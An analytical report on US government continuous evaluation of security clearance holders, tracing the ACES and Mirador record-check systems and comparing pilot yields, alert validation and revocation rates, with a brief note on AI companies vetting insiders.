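# Continuous evaluation pilots: what automated records checks reveal about people who already hold clearances

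## How clearance holders are rechecked, and what an automated check does

Continuous evaluation is the US government's name for automated checks of credit, criminal, travel and other records on people who already hold a security clearance. The checks run between the full background investigations that the government traditionally repeated every five or ten years. Defense Department researchers began testing the idea in 1998. Over the next two decades or so, the effort grew from a study of a few databases into a program for the department's entire cleared workforce.

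A company that develops advanced AI might also want to run this kind of check on employees it already trusts, because it has secrets to protect. The checks would be worth running only if they turn up enough information that is relevant to spying or leaking. Privacy and employment law determine whether the company may run them at all.

### Clearances and the people who grant them

A security clearance is a determination that a person is eligible for access to classified information. To see a particular document, the person must also show a need to know what is in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016). The government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), a Government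 Accountability Office (GAO) audit of continuous evaluation, reports that about 4.2 million government and contractor employees were eligible for a clearance in October 2015.

The process starts when an agency decides that a job requires access to classified information. The employee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about relatives, past addresses, debts, arrests, drug use and foreign contacts. An investigating agency checks the answers and sends a report to the employing agency, where adjudicators grant or refuse the clearance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for all these agencies and, according to ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation*, also operates its own records-checking system.

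Adjudicators work from 13 guidelines. In the version the president approved in December 2005, three concern allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference. Seven more cover money, crime, drugs, alcohol, mental and personality disorders, sexual behavior and personal conduct. The last three cover the handling of protected information, the use of computer systems and outside activities. The guidelines list conduct that raises a concern and circumstances that can allay it, so people do not automatically lose a clearance over a bad fact.

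Databases cover some of these areas far better than others. Debts and arrests leave records with credit bureaus and courts, while a shift in someone's loyalties usually doesn't. The results of automated checks will therefore lean towards financial problems and crime, whatever the real mix of problems among clearance holders.

### The gap between investigations

A clearance holder traditionally went through a fresh investigation, called a periodic reinvestigation, every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Agencies could reinvestigate sooner, but nothing required them to. Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler (2013) write in *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* that officials typically collected no information about the person between investigations. They relied on clearance holders to report their own problems, and on supervisors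 and colleagues to report any they noticed.

Self-reporting is unreliable because the people with the most to hide have the least reason to come forward. The fixed schedule was also a weakness, because everyone knew roughly when the next investigation would come. Researchers at the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), who did most of the early work on automated checks, made this argument to the department in 1999. They proposed checks at irregular times, which clearance holders could not predict and which would detect problems sooner after they happened.

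In practice the gap could be longer than five or ten years, because reinvestigations were slow. GAO reported that even the fastest 90 percent took more than 200 days on average in every quarter of fiscal year 2016. By June 2017 the main investigating bureau had a backlog of about 673,000 cases, roughly 183,000 of them reinvestigations.

### From a tax lien to a decision

In a hypothetical case, Pratt is a civilian supply planner for the Navy who received a Secret clearance in March 2013, so the next reinvestigation is due in March 2023. In April 2017, after two years of unpaid taxes, the Internal Revenue Service files a $38,000 lien, which is a legal claim on Pratt's property. The lien is a public record, but Pratt tells nobody at work. Under the old schedule, the Navy might well not have learned of the lien for nearly six years.

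If Pratt was among the half million people then in the Defense Department's continuous evaluation pilot, the lien would have taken a different route, starting with the questionnaire, Standard Form 86. The form provides the name, date of birth, Social Security number and addresses needed for a database search, as well as permission to run it. In a Federal Register notice (2014), the department limited the program to people who had signed the March 2010 version of the form or a later one, and had thereby agreed to continuous evaluation. Pratt signed in 2013 and qualified.

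Software then sends those details to outside databases and collects whatever matches. Defense officials told GAO that they ran these queries daily, monthly, quarterly or annually, depending on the source. The software might therefore find the lien within a day of its appearing in a database, or miss it for most of a year.

Many blameless people have records, so the software uses business rules to decide which cases a human should review. These rules are if-then statements with a threshold. Herbig and colleagues give an example in which the system must identify anyone whose clearance another federal agency ended for cause and who left this out of an earlier questionnaire. They removed the thresholds and sources even from this example before publication. In Pratt's case, a hypothetical rule might pick out any tax lien above $10,000 that the person has not already declared.

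Adjudicators, security policy officials and counterintelligence experts developed the rules in ACES, the research system that PERSEREC built. When adjudicators complained that an early version flagged too many minor issues, the researchers changed the financial thresholds in January 2003, and the share of people flagged fell by nearly half. Any count of people with "issues" therefore depends partly on the thresholds chosen, not only on people's conduct.

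Pratt's lien crosses the bar and becomes a flag, which means a record that has tripped a rule and that no human has yet examined. (Defense officials already call it an alert at this stage, and a *valid* alert once it has survived review.) The system sends the flag to a validation cell, a team of analysts at what was then the Defense Security Service. More severe flags go to the front of the queue. An analyst puts each one through three tests:

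1. Does the record concern the right person? A lien against a different Pratt with a similar birth date would drop out here.
2. Was the matter previously unknown? If Pratt had told the security office in May, the flag would fail this test, however large the debt.
3. Is it relevant to adjudication? A debt to the tax authorities falls under the guideline on financial considerations, so this one is.

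A supervisor reviews the analyst's conclusion in every case. If the flag passes all three tests, the analyst sends a report to Pratt's security manager, who handles clearance matters for the workplace. A person may still need to conduct an ordinary investigation to find out how the debt behind the lien arose and whether Pratt is paying it off. The results then go to an adjudicator, who decides whether Pratt remains eligible.

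The adjudicator applies the same guidelines as in a reinvestigation, and Pratt has the same rights: written notice, a chance to correct errors or offer mitigating facts, and an appeal. An instalment agreement with the tax authorities would probably help. Most of the cases the department had closed by February 2017 ended with a favorable decision.

Other agencies organized the human follow-up differently. The State Department, which has authority to run its own investigations, did its own follow-up and filed minor matters such as traffic violations for the next reinvestigation. ODNI's system sends alerts to subscribing agencies, whose security officials verify them, according to its Federal Register notice (2021). The software itself does not take away a clearance in any of these arrangements.

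### ACES and Mirador

The Defense Department used two systems. The first, the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES), remained a research system. It grew out of a small project in the early 1990s to spare clerks from collating printed credit reports by hand. In April 1999 the department asked PERSEREC for a prototype that could pull records from several databases, compare them with set thresholds, identify cases that needed an early reinvestigation, and forward the results.

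The first full version of ACES, in use from 2004 to 2009, could start 5,000 checks a week, but a batch took more than three weeks to finish. Some data owners received their requests on a compact disc, usually by courier, and sent the answers back the same way. Agencies ordered and paid for checks as they wanted them, so ACES produced snapshots of a workforce. By 2013 it drew on more than 40 government and commercial sources but was still not in production use.

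The department built Mirador, the operational system, to check enrolled people repeatedly and spot adverse information in near real time. As of February 2017, it had seven data sources in place and nine more in testing or otherwise under way, and staff still had to enroll people by hand. GAO described the seven only in broad terms, as covering suspicious financial and criminal activity, among other things. *Security Clearance Process*, an article in the trade publication ClearanceJobs, gives a fuller list from a later date. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Continuing Evaluation System (ACES) Pilot* (2007), prepared before the agency tried ACES on its own staff, gives a detailed inventory of that system's data sources.

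| Kind of record | ACES (DHS, 2007) | Mirador (ClearanceJobs, later list) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Reports from Experian, Equifax and TransUnion | Credit reports |
| Suspicious money movements | Treasury financial databases | Treasury's financial crimes network (FinCEN) and LexisNexis |
| Crime | FBI and state criminal histories; lists of wanted persons, sex offenders and people on supervised release | Various law enforcement sources |
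| Foreign travel | Commercial and private flights; land border crossings | Travel data through DHS |
| Terrorism and sanctions | US, Canadian and British lists | Watchlists through DHS |
| Property | Real estate, vehicles, boats and aircraft | Not itemized |
| Courts and licenses | Civil and criminal court records; professional licenses | Other public records and open sources |
| Government personnel files | Pay, discharge, drug-test and clearance records | Not itemized |
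| Identity and immigration | Social Security number verification; citizenship and visa records | Not itemized |

The research system was broader than the operational one, but the difference was smaller than it looks from comparing forty sources with seven categories. Twelve of the 33 entries in the DHS inventory are government pay, personnel and drug-test files, with separate entries for officers' pay, enlisted pay and reserve pay. By 2020 the government had settled on a simpler scheme, with seven categories of required data (ODNI, 2020): clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, and commercial public records.

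The systems also handled flagged cases differently, which affects how their results compare. In the ACES pilots, flagged cases went to adjudicators, who screened them and then filled in evaluation forms. With Mirador, the validation cell screened the cases first. A percentage from an ACES pilot may therefore count people the software flagged, while a percentage from the later program may count people whose records had already passed three tests.

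### Records checks and computer monitoring

Nothing in the table shows what a person does on a computer. If a clearance holder pays every bill but copies ten thousand classified files, the copying won't appear in a credit report or court docket. Organizations look for it with user activity monitoring, which tracks what people do on the organization's own networks.

The government treats network monitoring and continuous evaluation as separate tools. A presidential memorandum of November 2012 set minimum standards for insider threat programs, which are meant to prevent harm by people with authorized access. It listed three components: monitoring activity on government networks, continued evaluation of personnel security information, and employee training. The continuous evaluation pilots tested records checks, so their results are not evidence about whether monitoring downloads or logins works.

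In its 2014 notice, the Defense Department said the continuous evaluation system might hold evidence of unauthorized computer use, and it listed systems that monitor misuse of government computers as possible sources. An incident caught by network monitors could therefore go to the same adjudicator as Pratt's lien. The notice also allowed for social media posts, but only those visible to the public.

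### From 1998 to 2026

- 1998 to early 2000: PERSEREC runs the Database Matching Pilot Study, which compares 15 databases with a sample of 18,000 people who had recently gone through background investigations.
- 2002 to 2005: ACES checks current clearance holders for the first time, initially in the Air Force and then for seven of the Defense Department's eight adjudication offices.
- 2007 to 2008: the Department of Homeland Security becomes the first outside department to try ACES.
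- June 2008: an executive order gives continuous evaluation a place in federal clearance policy. The first target date for putting it into practice across government, in 2010, passes without result.
- September 2013: a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard leads the White House and the Pentagon to review how the government grants and renews clearances.
- October 2014: the Defense Department starts its continuous evaluation pilot with about 100,000 people. Enrollment reaches 225,000 in December 2015 and 500,000 a year later.
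- January 2018: ODNI issues a directive on continuous evaluation for the whole government, as ClearanceJobs reported.
- October 2021: Defense personnel come under continuous vetting, according to Nextgov's *DOD personnel now subject to 'continuous vetting'* (2021).
- End of June 2026: the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the government's main investigating agency, retires periodic reinvestigations with few exceptions.

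Continuous vetting, the name used since 2021, covers more than the pilots did. It combines automated records checks with information from the person's own agency and investigative steps that a date or event can trigger. It also replaced reinvestigations, which the pilots had only supplemented.

That outcome was in doubt for years. A 2008 reform plan called for automated checks to replace reinvestigations, but by 2017 ODNI's documents showed that this was no longer the intent. Defense officials told GAO at the time that they could not afford to do both. The replacement went ahead anyway and was nearly complete before the formal announcement. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, the number of reinvestigations scheduled fell from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025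 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026.

Reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered will still go ahead. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the reinvestigations that remain in the national security workforce now serve mainly to resolve significant issues raised by continuous vetting. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), cleared contractors at every level must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, partly because automated checks work better with current information. The old cycle for someone with a Secret clearance was ten years.

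## Unreported derogatory information: what the pilots of 1998 to 2013 found

Derogatory information is any fact that counts against a person under the federal clearance guidelines, such as an arrest or a large unpaid debt. The yield of a records check is the percentage of people checked who turn out to have derogatory information that the government didn't already know about. If a check of 1,000 clearance holders finds new derogatory information about 24 of them, the yield is 2.4 percent.

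Most of the early pilots reported only the share of people flagged, which is higher than the yield of new information because some flags concern matters already on file. Among people who already held clearances, the flagged share ranged from 3 percent in a test begun in 2004 to about 22 percent in an Army pilot begun in 2012. These two figures should not be averaged because the pilots checked different people against different rules.

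### Who did the counting

Nearly all the figures come from the people who built the system. Herbig and colleagues summarize each pilot in an appendix to their history of ACES. The full reports on the main pilots are unclassified but marked For Official Use Only, which keeps them from general release. Chandler, the history's third author, worked at PERSEREC and had co-written the restricted reports on the database matching study, the beta test, the Homeland Security pilot and a 2012 pilot on contractors. The first two authors, Herbig and Zimmerman, worked for a Northrop Grumman company.

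PERSEREC also had reason to want good results. The center moved from one trial to the next as agencies showed interest and provided money. In the preface to the history, PERSEREC's director presents ACES as faster and cheaper than human investigators and often better at finding problems.

The counts may still be right, and Herbig and colleagues do report awkward results, including cases that ACES missed. The bigger worry is that they do not say, for any pilot, how many records turned out to belong to the wrong person, and that they seldom break the findings down by type of problem.

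### Tests on completed investigations

The Database Matching Pilot Study, which began in October 1998, covered 15 databases that investigators did not routinely check at the time, including immigration, court, tax, bank and driver's license records. The owners of 11 of these agreed to let PERSEREC use their data in live cases. Investigators at three field offices in Northern California received the results for 500 people and rated each source. Only 365 cases remained at the end. The study lost 61 cases because investigators had not completed the evaluation forms. It lost others because people had moved away, left their jobs or declined an interview, and one because an employer caught an applicant embezzling.

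Every database proved valuable to at least some investigators in some cases, but the other half of the study gives a better idea of how often the databases held any information. Researchers matched all 15 against a sample of 18,000 people by Social Security number, without using their identities. They divided the sample into nine groups, covering military, civilian and contractor personnel at each of three levels of access. The highest level was Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), a category of intelligence material that requires separate approval.

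Herbig and colleagues give examples that involve small numbers of people. Banks had filed suspicious activity reports, which signal possible money laundering or other serious financial crime, on three of the 18,000. Another 36 had not reported military discharges for unsuitability. In three groups with Secret or Top Secret clearances, 1.5 percent of people appeared in a federal database of parents at least $500 behind on child support.

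Three people in 18,000 is one in 6,000, and 36 is one in 500. No single source of that kind would yield much, so a system has to query many of them. The study does not give an overall yield for continuous evaluation. Everyone in the sample had recently been through an investigation, which left little time for new problems to develop.

Yield does not count the problems that a check misses. Estimating those requires cases in which the problems are already known from another source. Timm, who had also worked on the database matching study, used 11,065 reinvestigations that the Office of Personnel Management had closed. Timm compared the investigators' reports with ACES checks on the same people to see how many of the known serious cases the checks would have caught.

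If the automated checks caught serious cases as readily as investigators did, the department could drop the five-year reinvestigation for Top Secret holders, run cheap checks on everyone at irregular times, and spend part of the savings on full investigations of the people flagged. According to Timm's 2001 report, ACES could "dramatically decrease" the number of reinvestigations that needed extra work, with "practically no decrease" in the number of serious cases identified. Herbig and colleagues repeat those phrases without giving the underlying percentages.

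This test measured ACES against the investigators' findings, so ACES could get a perfect score even if both the investigators and the databases had missed a problem.

In another PERSEREC project from 2001, however, researchers compared the sources that investigators used in Top Secret reinvestigations and found that three of them identified almost every case with a potential issue: the security questionnaire, the interview with the clearance holder, and credit records. The same three identified every case in which any of the four agencies studied had revoked or denied a clearance. Interviews with neighbors and coworkers cost far more and produced the least relevant information.

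The result supports automated credit checks. But two of the three productive sources depend on what the clearance holder is willing to disclose, and a database query between investigations includes no interview.

An early assessment from outside the development team, Verry's (2002) Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Resource impact on DOD Single Scope Background Investigation-Periodic Reinvestigation initiative (SSBI-PR)*, compared the cost, schedule and performance of ACES with those of the existing process. Verry concluded that ACES, combined with a cheaper, phased form of reinvestigation, could identify more problem cases with no extra resources. Verry projected this from adjudicated cases, because no one had yet run ACES on people between their investigations and passed the results to adjudicators.

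### Thresholds in the Air Force pilot

In 2002, PERSEREC ran checks on 14,120 people with Air Force Top Secret or SCI access and referred the cases of concern to adjudicators who could act on them. The researchers soon found that some of these people had left the military and no longer held a clearance. They stopped the trial, added data sources to filter these people out, and met in April with officials from all eight Defense Department adjudication offices to revise the business rules.

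In July, ACES checked another 9,700 cases under the revised rules and flagged 9.31 percent of them, about 900 people. More than half of the adjudicators who answered a survey said that too many of the issues were minor. New financial thresholds in January 2003 lowered the share flagged to roughly 5 percent, which would mean about 400 fewer cases among the same 9,700 people.

The adjudicators, who had to work through the files, thought the stricter rules were better. A counterintelligence officer might have preferred a lower threshold, since a modest debt can be an early sign of trouble even when it would never lead anyone to lose a clearance. Herbig and colleagues report no follow-up on the cases the stricter rules excluded, so the pilot cannot show whether any of them later became serious.

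### The beta test of 2004 and 2005

The next trial is the most useful of the early ones, because adjudicators recorded what they did with the cases. It covered 12,710 people with Top Secret or SCI access, at least 1,500 from each of seven adjudication offices. All were about two and a half years into the five-year reinvestigation cycle. ACES queried 28 government and commercial sources, and the researchers sent the results to adjudicators in batches several weeks apart.

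From the percentages that Herbig and colleagues report, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

- ACES flagged 3 percent of the 12,710, or about 381 people.
- Adjudicators found new information or issues of interest in 80.6 percent of the flagged cases, or about 307. That is a yield of 2.4 percent.
- Adjudicators took some form of action in 23.4 percent of the flagged cases, or about 89. That is 0.7 percent of everyone checked.

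The 3 percent is a rounded figure, so the number flagged could have been from about 318 to 444, and the share of people facing action from 0.6 to 0.8 percent. The main text of the history is easy to misread on this point. Herbig and colleagues write there that ACES found new information of concern in 80 percent of "the cases", by which they mean 80 percent of the 3 percent who were flagged.

They also treat action as a sign that an issue was serious. That is reasonable up to a point, but "some form of adjudicative action" could mean a revocation or something much milder, and they do not say how many of the 89 people lost a clearance.

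Some of the cases were serious. One person had tax liens of more than $185,000, another had tested positive for amphetamines, and a third had arrests for several felonies, including abuse and assault. Investigators and other sources had not previously identified these problems. The history gives no count of other cases this serious.

In 84.5 percent of cases, adjudicators said they would want to see similar ones in future. This was slightly more often than they found anything new, so some evidently thought a report useful even when it repeated what they knew. They also asked for further changes to remove minor and already known matters, and PERSEREC adjusted the financial rules again in 2005.

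PERSEREC sampled at least 1,500 people from every office, so small offices made up a larger share of the sample than of the workforce. The rate for all Top Secret holders in the department could therefore have been higher or lower than the 3 percent found in the sample.

### What the checks missed at Homeland Security

DHS said in its 2007 privacy assessment that it planned to submit about 20,000 people to ACES, which would query around 38 databases. Eight parts of the department, including the Secret Service and the Coast Guard, eventually supplied 12,802 cases. About half concerned people under investigation, either for a first clearance or for a periodic reinvestigation. The other 6,395 were continuous evaluation cases, involving people checked between investigations.

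Herbig and colleagues report that ACES identified security issues in 10.7 percent of the cases under investigation and in 4.3 percent of those between investigations, or about 275 people. The second figure may overstate the yield because it is unclear whether adjudicators had confirmed that all of those issues were new. DHS had asked adjudicators to decide whether an earlier investigation had already identified each issue and whether any new issues had merit, but they completed surveys for only 1,015 cases.

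The same surveys are the best evidence of what ACES missed. It failed to find known issues in 108 of the surveyed initial investigations and reinvestigations, which is at least a tenth of them, since there were 1,015 surveys in all. In 72.2 percent of the 108, ACES had flagged the person for something else, so an adjudicator would have looked at the file anyway.

That left 30 cases in which ACES flagged no issue. In 16 of them, the problem had come out only in the interview with the person. Nine involved information from the security questionnaire, and nine involved issues that ACES could have caught with different business rules. These groups total 34, presumably because some cases had more than one issue. DHS had planned to give PERSEREC the completed questionnaires, but according to Herbig and colleagues, ACES did not have them for this pilot.

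None of the 30 people was refused a clearance or lost one, which the developers count in the system's favor. This is fairly weak evidence, since zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent, and most people with a security issue keep their clearances anyway. There is also no matching count of misses for the 6,395 people who were between investigations, because nobody was interviewing them and there was nothing to compare the databases with.

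ACES also found 27 cases in which previous investigations had missed issues that already existed. A better investigation might have caught them.

### Automated checks inside full investigations

From 2008 the government was also considering automated checks as part of the initial investigation, and several pilots tested them for that purpose. These pilots' success rates measure the share of known problems that a given method detected, so they are not comparable to the much lower yields above.

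In a 2008 comparison on Army cases, the traditional full investigation and three strategies built around automated checks each detected between 83 and 89 percent of issues and identified between 96 and 98 percent of the people with any issue. In a pilot on 3,250 Navy investigations in 2010 and 2011, the automated strategy would have detected 99.7 percent of adverse issues among military and contractor personnel seeking Secret clearances, compared with 99.2 percent for the traditional method.

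In the 2008 comparison, the researchers credited the automated strategies with information common to every approach, including admissions on the questionnaire and criminal records checks, so the results do not show that databases alone find nearly everything. In the Navy pilot, the questionnaire was again the most productive source, and the traditional checks found more issues in some areas. Herbig and colleagues call the Navy results "nuanced".

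A pilot on 1,478 Army recruits, which ran from May 2011 to March 2012, comes closer to testing the databases alone. ACES by itself identified most of the recruits who had issues. It also identified more than half of the issues in the follow-up investigations that included an interview, but missed a large minority. Unlike clearance holders, the recruits had all just filled in a questionnaire.

Three other projects add little evidence. In August 2012 the Army tried ACES in its internal investigations and called the results useful, but the developers gave no details because the work was sensitive. The State Department's trial on about 1,000 closed investigations was unfinished when the history appeared in 2013, and a trial on military applicants was just starting.

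### Two accounts of the Army pilot

In June 2012, the Army and PERSEREC started the pilot that flagged the largest share of people. They ran ACES on a random sample of 4,000 cleared Army personnel. They also searched social media and bought public records, such as bankruptcies, liens, court judgments and jail bookings, from a commercial provider. At the same time, a vendor tested an algorithm for scoring how much risk each person posed.

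Herbig and colleagues report that about 22 percent of the cases had security flags and roughly 5 percent led to a special investigation. By 16 May 2013 the Army had revoked 35 clearances and given 18 people conditional access, which lets someone keep a clearance on stated terms. Twenty-four people had more than $25,000 in unpaid debt that they had not reported. Of those with issues, 13 percent had problems under two or more of the adjudicative guidelines.

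The figures made public in 2014 were different. ClearanceJobs reported that, according to an interagency review led by the White House budget office, the pilot had covered 3,370 people, of whom 21.7 percent had unreported derogatory information and 3 percent had serious issues.

The Department of Defense's internal review of the Navy Yard shooting gives the most detailed official account. In "a sample of 3,370 Army service members, civilian employees, and contractor personnel", ACES identified 731 people with previously unreported derogatory information, which prompted 176 reinvestigations. The review then states that "of this group, 99 individuals had serious derogatory information", such as financial issues, domestic abuse, drug abuse and prostitution. The Army revoked the clearances of 55 of the 99 and suspended the access of the other 44.

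"Of this group" could refer to the 731 or to the 176. Either way, the 99 are already part of the 21.7 percent. Federal News Radio (2015) mistakenly counted the 99 separately, reporting that "another 3 percent" had serious information.

The two accounts almost certainly describe the same pilot. The 731 people are 21.7 percent of 3,370 and the 176 reinvestigations are 5.2 percent, which match the developers' figures of 22 and 5 percent. Revocations could have grown from 35 to 55 as more cases closed after May 2013.

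Neither account explains why only 3,370 of the 4,000 people sampled were tested. The other 630 or so may have left the Army or lost their eligibility before the checks ran, as happened in the Air Force pilot. The later account also omits the 18 people with conditional access, and in it all 99 serious cases ended in revocation or suspension. The 18 may have been outside the 99, or their status may have changed.

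The difference in wording matters more. Herbig and colleagues write that 22 percent of cases had flags, while the department describes almost the same share as people with previously unreported derogatory information. These may not be the same, because about a fifth of the flags in the beta test held nothing new. The share of people in the Army pilot with previously unreported derogatory information could therefore have been somewhat below 21.7 percent.

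Most of what the pilot found was also fairly minor. Of the 731 people, 555 had nothing that prompted a reinvestigation. Ninety-nine people, or 2.9 percent of everyone tested, lost their clearances or had their access suspended pending a final decision.

Based on these results, the Department of Defense (2014) ordered a series of further pilots with ACES. The much larger pilot that began that October gave a better measure of how many flags human reviewers confirm.

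### How much people report without a check

The number of unreported problems depends partly on how well ordinary reporting works. The Department of Defense was receiving about 45,000 incident reports a year on cleared personnel, most of them based on self-reports. At that time, more than two million of its employees and contractors were eligible for access to classified information or for other sensitive positions. Even if every report concerned a different person, the reports covered no more than about 2 percent of these people each year.

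Top Secret holders may report less. Bill Henderson, a former background investigator, told Federal News Radio about figures suggesting that only about 8,000 of a million Top Secret holders, or 0.8 percent, file an incident report in a typical year. The beta test found new information on 2.4 percent of a similar population after about two and a half years, or roughly 1 percent a year. If Henderson's secondhand figure is right, records checks would have produced about as many cases as the existing reporting system did.

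Tax debts suggest that many problems arise after the original investigation. Kowal (2015), in *Enhanced continuous evaluation of Army personnel planned*, cites a GAO finding that more than 80,000 Defense Department employees and contractors with clearances owed $730 million in unpaid federal taxes in June 2012. About 31 percent already owed money when they got their clearances, so the rest must have fallen behind later. The average debt was around $9,000. A reporting threshold of $10,000 would miss many of these people, and lowering it to $5,000 would catch more of them.

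"Unreported" doesn't have to mean the person hid something, though. Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, held a Secret clearance. While Alexis was on active duty, police arrested him twice, once over the firing of a gun, and the Navy formally disciplined him for other misconduct. His command entered none of this in the security system, because his job did not involve classified information and the command did not think it had to report it. If a records check had found the arrests, they would have counted as previously unreported, although the Navy had known about the misconduct for years.

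### Why the results run from 3 to 22 percent

| Pilot | People checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, July 2002 rules | 9,700 with Top Secret or SCI access | 9.31% |
| Air Force, January 2003 thresholds | Apparently the same group | About 5% |
| Beta test, 2004–05 | 12,710 with Top Secret or SCI access, midway between reinvestigations | 3% |
| Homeland Security, 2007–08 | 6,395 checked between investigations | 4.3% |
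| Army, begun 2012 | 3,370 from a random sample of cleared personnel | 21.7% |

Thresholds for flagging are the best-documented cause of the variation. The Air Force pilot showed their effect, and PERSEREC could recalibrate the rules for each trial. If the Army pilot used looser rules than the beta test, it would have flagged more people from the same set of records.

Higher thresholds cannot be the whole explanation, because they mostly remove minor cases and should leave the serious ones in place. In the Army pilot, 2.9 percent of people lost a clearance or had their access suspended, about the same as the entire share flagged in the beta test. The Army sample must have had more serious problems, or the Army must have searched better or acted more severely.

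The Army pilot searched more widely than the beta test, which used 28 sources. ACES had more than 40 by 2013, and the Army added social media and commercial public records. Jail bookings could plausibly have produced some of the extra cases, since an arrest can appear there before a court acts. But Herbig and colleagues do not say how many of the Army's flags came from each source.

The people also differed. Everyone in the beta test had Top Secret or SCI access, which required the most thorough type of investigation. A random sample of cleared Army personnel would include many with only a Secret clearance, which required a much lighter investigation. The choice of people can make a large difference to the share flagged. In the Homeland Security pilot, within the same department and using the same system, that share was two and a half times as high among people under investigation as among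 those between investigations.

A longer time since the last investigation also raises the rate. If new problems arise steadily, the beta test's 3 percent after two and a half years would grow to about 6 percent after five, and an agency might not reinvestigate a Secret holder for ten. A sample with many Secret holders could then easily show double the beta test's rate from time alone.

The pilots also counted different things as new. An issue might have arisen since the last investigation, the investigation might have missed it, or a supervisor might have known about it without telling the security office. The beta test separated flags from information that was new to adjudicators, but the published Army figures do not.

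None of these causes has to be very large, since three separate doublings would turn 3 percent into 24 percent. The published results do not show how much each cause contributed, because several things changed from one pilot to the next.

One pilot could have isolated the effect of time since the last investigation. Between April and September 2012, PERSEREC randomly selected 2,500 contractors with SCI eligibility and divided them into five groups by the number of years since their last investigation, from one to four and a half. After PERSEREC removed six people, each group had nearly 500. All went through the same ACES checks, and one agency adjudicated the results. PERSEREC wanted to find the interval at which a check gave the most value for its cost.

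The results printed under this pilot in the history seem to belong to a different study. They compare three automated strategies with a traditional initial investigation, much as in the 2008 Army comparison, and include nothing on the five groups. The detection rates run up to 78 percent, which can't sensibly be read as a yield because it would mean that almost four in five cleared contractors had a security problem. The pilot's own report, by Helton-Fauth, Ainslie and Chandler, carries the restricted marking, and the history gives no yield for any of the five groups.

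## Valid alerts and lost clearances: results from half a million people and more

A valid alert is a flag that an analyst has confirmed as correctly matched, previously unknown and relevant to the clearance decision. Most of the pilots before 2014 reported only flags. The Defense Department's next pilot, which began in October 2014 with about 100,000 people, counted alerts, valid alerts and outcomes separately.

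By February 2017 the pilot covered half a million people, and Mirador, the department's checking system, had produced 12,400 alerts. Analysts had found about one in six of them valid. Sixty-two cases had ended in a revocation, a condition on the clearance or a warning, about one for every 8,000 people enrolled. The government now reports new alerts at roughly nine times the pilot's rate, but it does not publish how many of them result in a lost clearance.

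### From 12,400 alerts to 62 unfavorable decisions

The department gave its counts to GAO, which published them in November 2017. The percentages below follow from those counts.

| Stage, as of February 2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 500,000 | |
| Alerts | 12,400 | |
| Valid alerts | 2,064 | 16.6% of alerts |
| People with a valid alert | 1,816 | 0.36% of people enrolled |
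| Finished cases | 1,307 | |
| Closed favorably | 859 | 65.7% of finished cases |
| Person left or no longer needed access | 375 | 28.7% of finished cases |
| Revocation, condition or warning | 62 | 4.7% of finished cases |

The three outcomes add up to 1,296, which leaves 11 finished cases unexplained. They may have ended some other way, or someone may have miscounted. The department's adjudication office kept these figures by hand, and officials told GAO that they needed to automate the work. The gap is less than 1 percent of the finished cases, but if all 11 had gone against the clearance holder, the smallest category would grow from 62 to 73.

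In about two-thirds of the finished cases, adjudicators let the person keep the clearance and added the new information to the file, where it could count for more if a second problem turned up. An alert can therefore be valid (true, new and relevant) without showing that the person is unfit to hold a clearance.

The 375 cases in which people left or no longer needed access are harder to interpret. Some would have left anyway, since enlistments end and contractors move to other projects. Others may have resigned or lost their assignments because of what the check found. The department put them all in one category. Of the 921 other cases, all of which reached a decision, 62 (6.7 percent) went against the person to some degree. Because a warning leaves the clearance in place and a condition limits it, probably fewer than 62 people lost a clearance.

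Another 500 to 750 cases were unfinished, depending on whether the department counted a "case" as a person or as an alert. These may have been more serious than the finished ones, because a minor debt can be settled quickly, while a serious allegation may need an investigation, a written notice and an appeal. The 4.7 percent figure could therefore have risen as the remaining cases closed.

### Forty-eight revocations

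A later count covers only revocations. In September 2017 Daniel Payne, who directed the Defense Security Service and was responsible for the program, said that 48 of the 500,000 people had lost their clearances. That is about one in 10,400. Federal News Network (2017), which reported his remarks, misstated how often the government reinvestigated clearance holders, but it quoted Payne directly on the figure of 48.

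The 48 should not be added to the 62, because some of the revocations are probably already counted in the earlier figure. The rest would have come from cases still open in February. Payne also said that commanders and supervisors sometimes responded more mildly, by talking to people about their behavior, issuing letters of warning or cutting off access to certain data.

One in 10,400 is much lower than the rates in the earlier pilots. In the beta test of 2004 and 2005, adjudicators took some form of action on about 0.7 percent of the people checked. In the Army pilot, where the software flagged about 22 percent of people, roughly one person in 60 lost a clearance.

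Several differences would push the Mirador figure down. As of February 2017 the system had only seven data sources, while ACES had drawn on more than 40. More than half of the people in the pilot had joined within the previous 14 months, so the system had had little time to catch anything. The revocation rates differ by a factor of about 170, which is a lot for fewer sources and shorter enrollment to explain alone, so the settings may have mattered too. If Mirador mostly reported recent events and ACES reported everything still on file, the Army pilot would have picked up years of old problems in a single pass. The department has not published the business rules for either system.

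### Why five alerts in six were not valid

More than 10,000 of the pilot's alerts were not on the valid list. Some may still have been waiting for an analyst in February 2017, so the share that eventually proved valid could be higher than one in six. The rest failed at least one of the three tests.

Payne told Federal News Network that the staff first checked that an alert concerned the Defense Department employee and not somebody with a similar name. Public records do not always include a Social Security number or a date of birth. If a county court lists a judgment against a "D. Pratt" without a birth date, the software can plausibly match it to a clearance holder named Pratt who once lived in that county. An analyst then has to look for an old address, a middle name or some other detail that confirms or rules out the match.

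Even rare mistaken matches can cause a lot of work. If the software wrongly linked 1 percent of the people in the pilot to a stranger's record, it would produce 5,000 false alerts, more than twice the number of valid ones. The designers could require a closer match before the system raises an alert, but it would then miss real records that contain a misspelled name or an old address.

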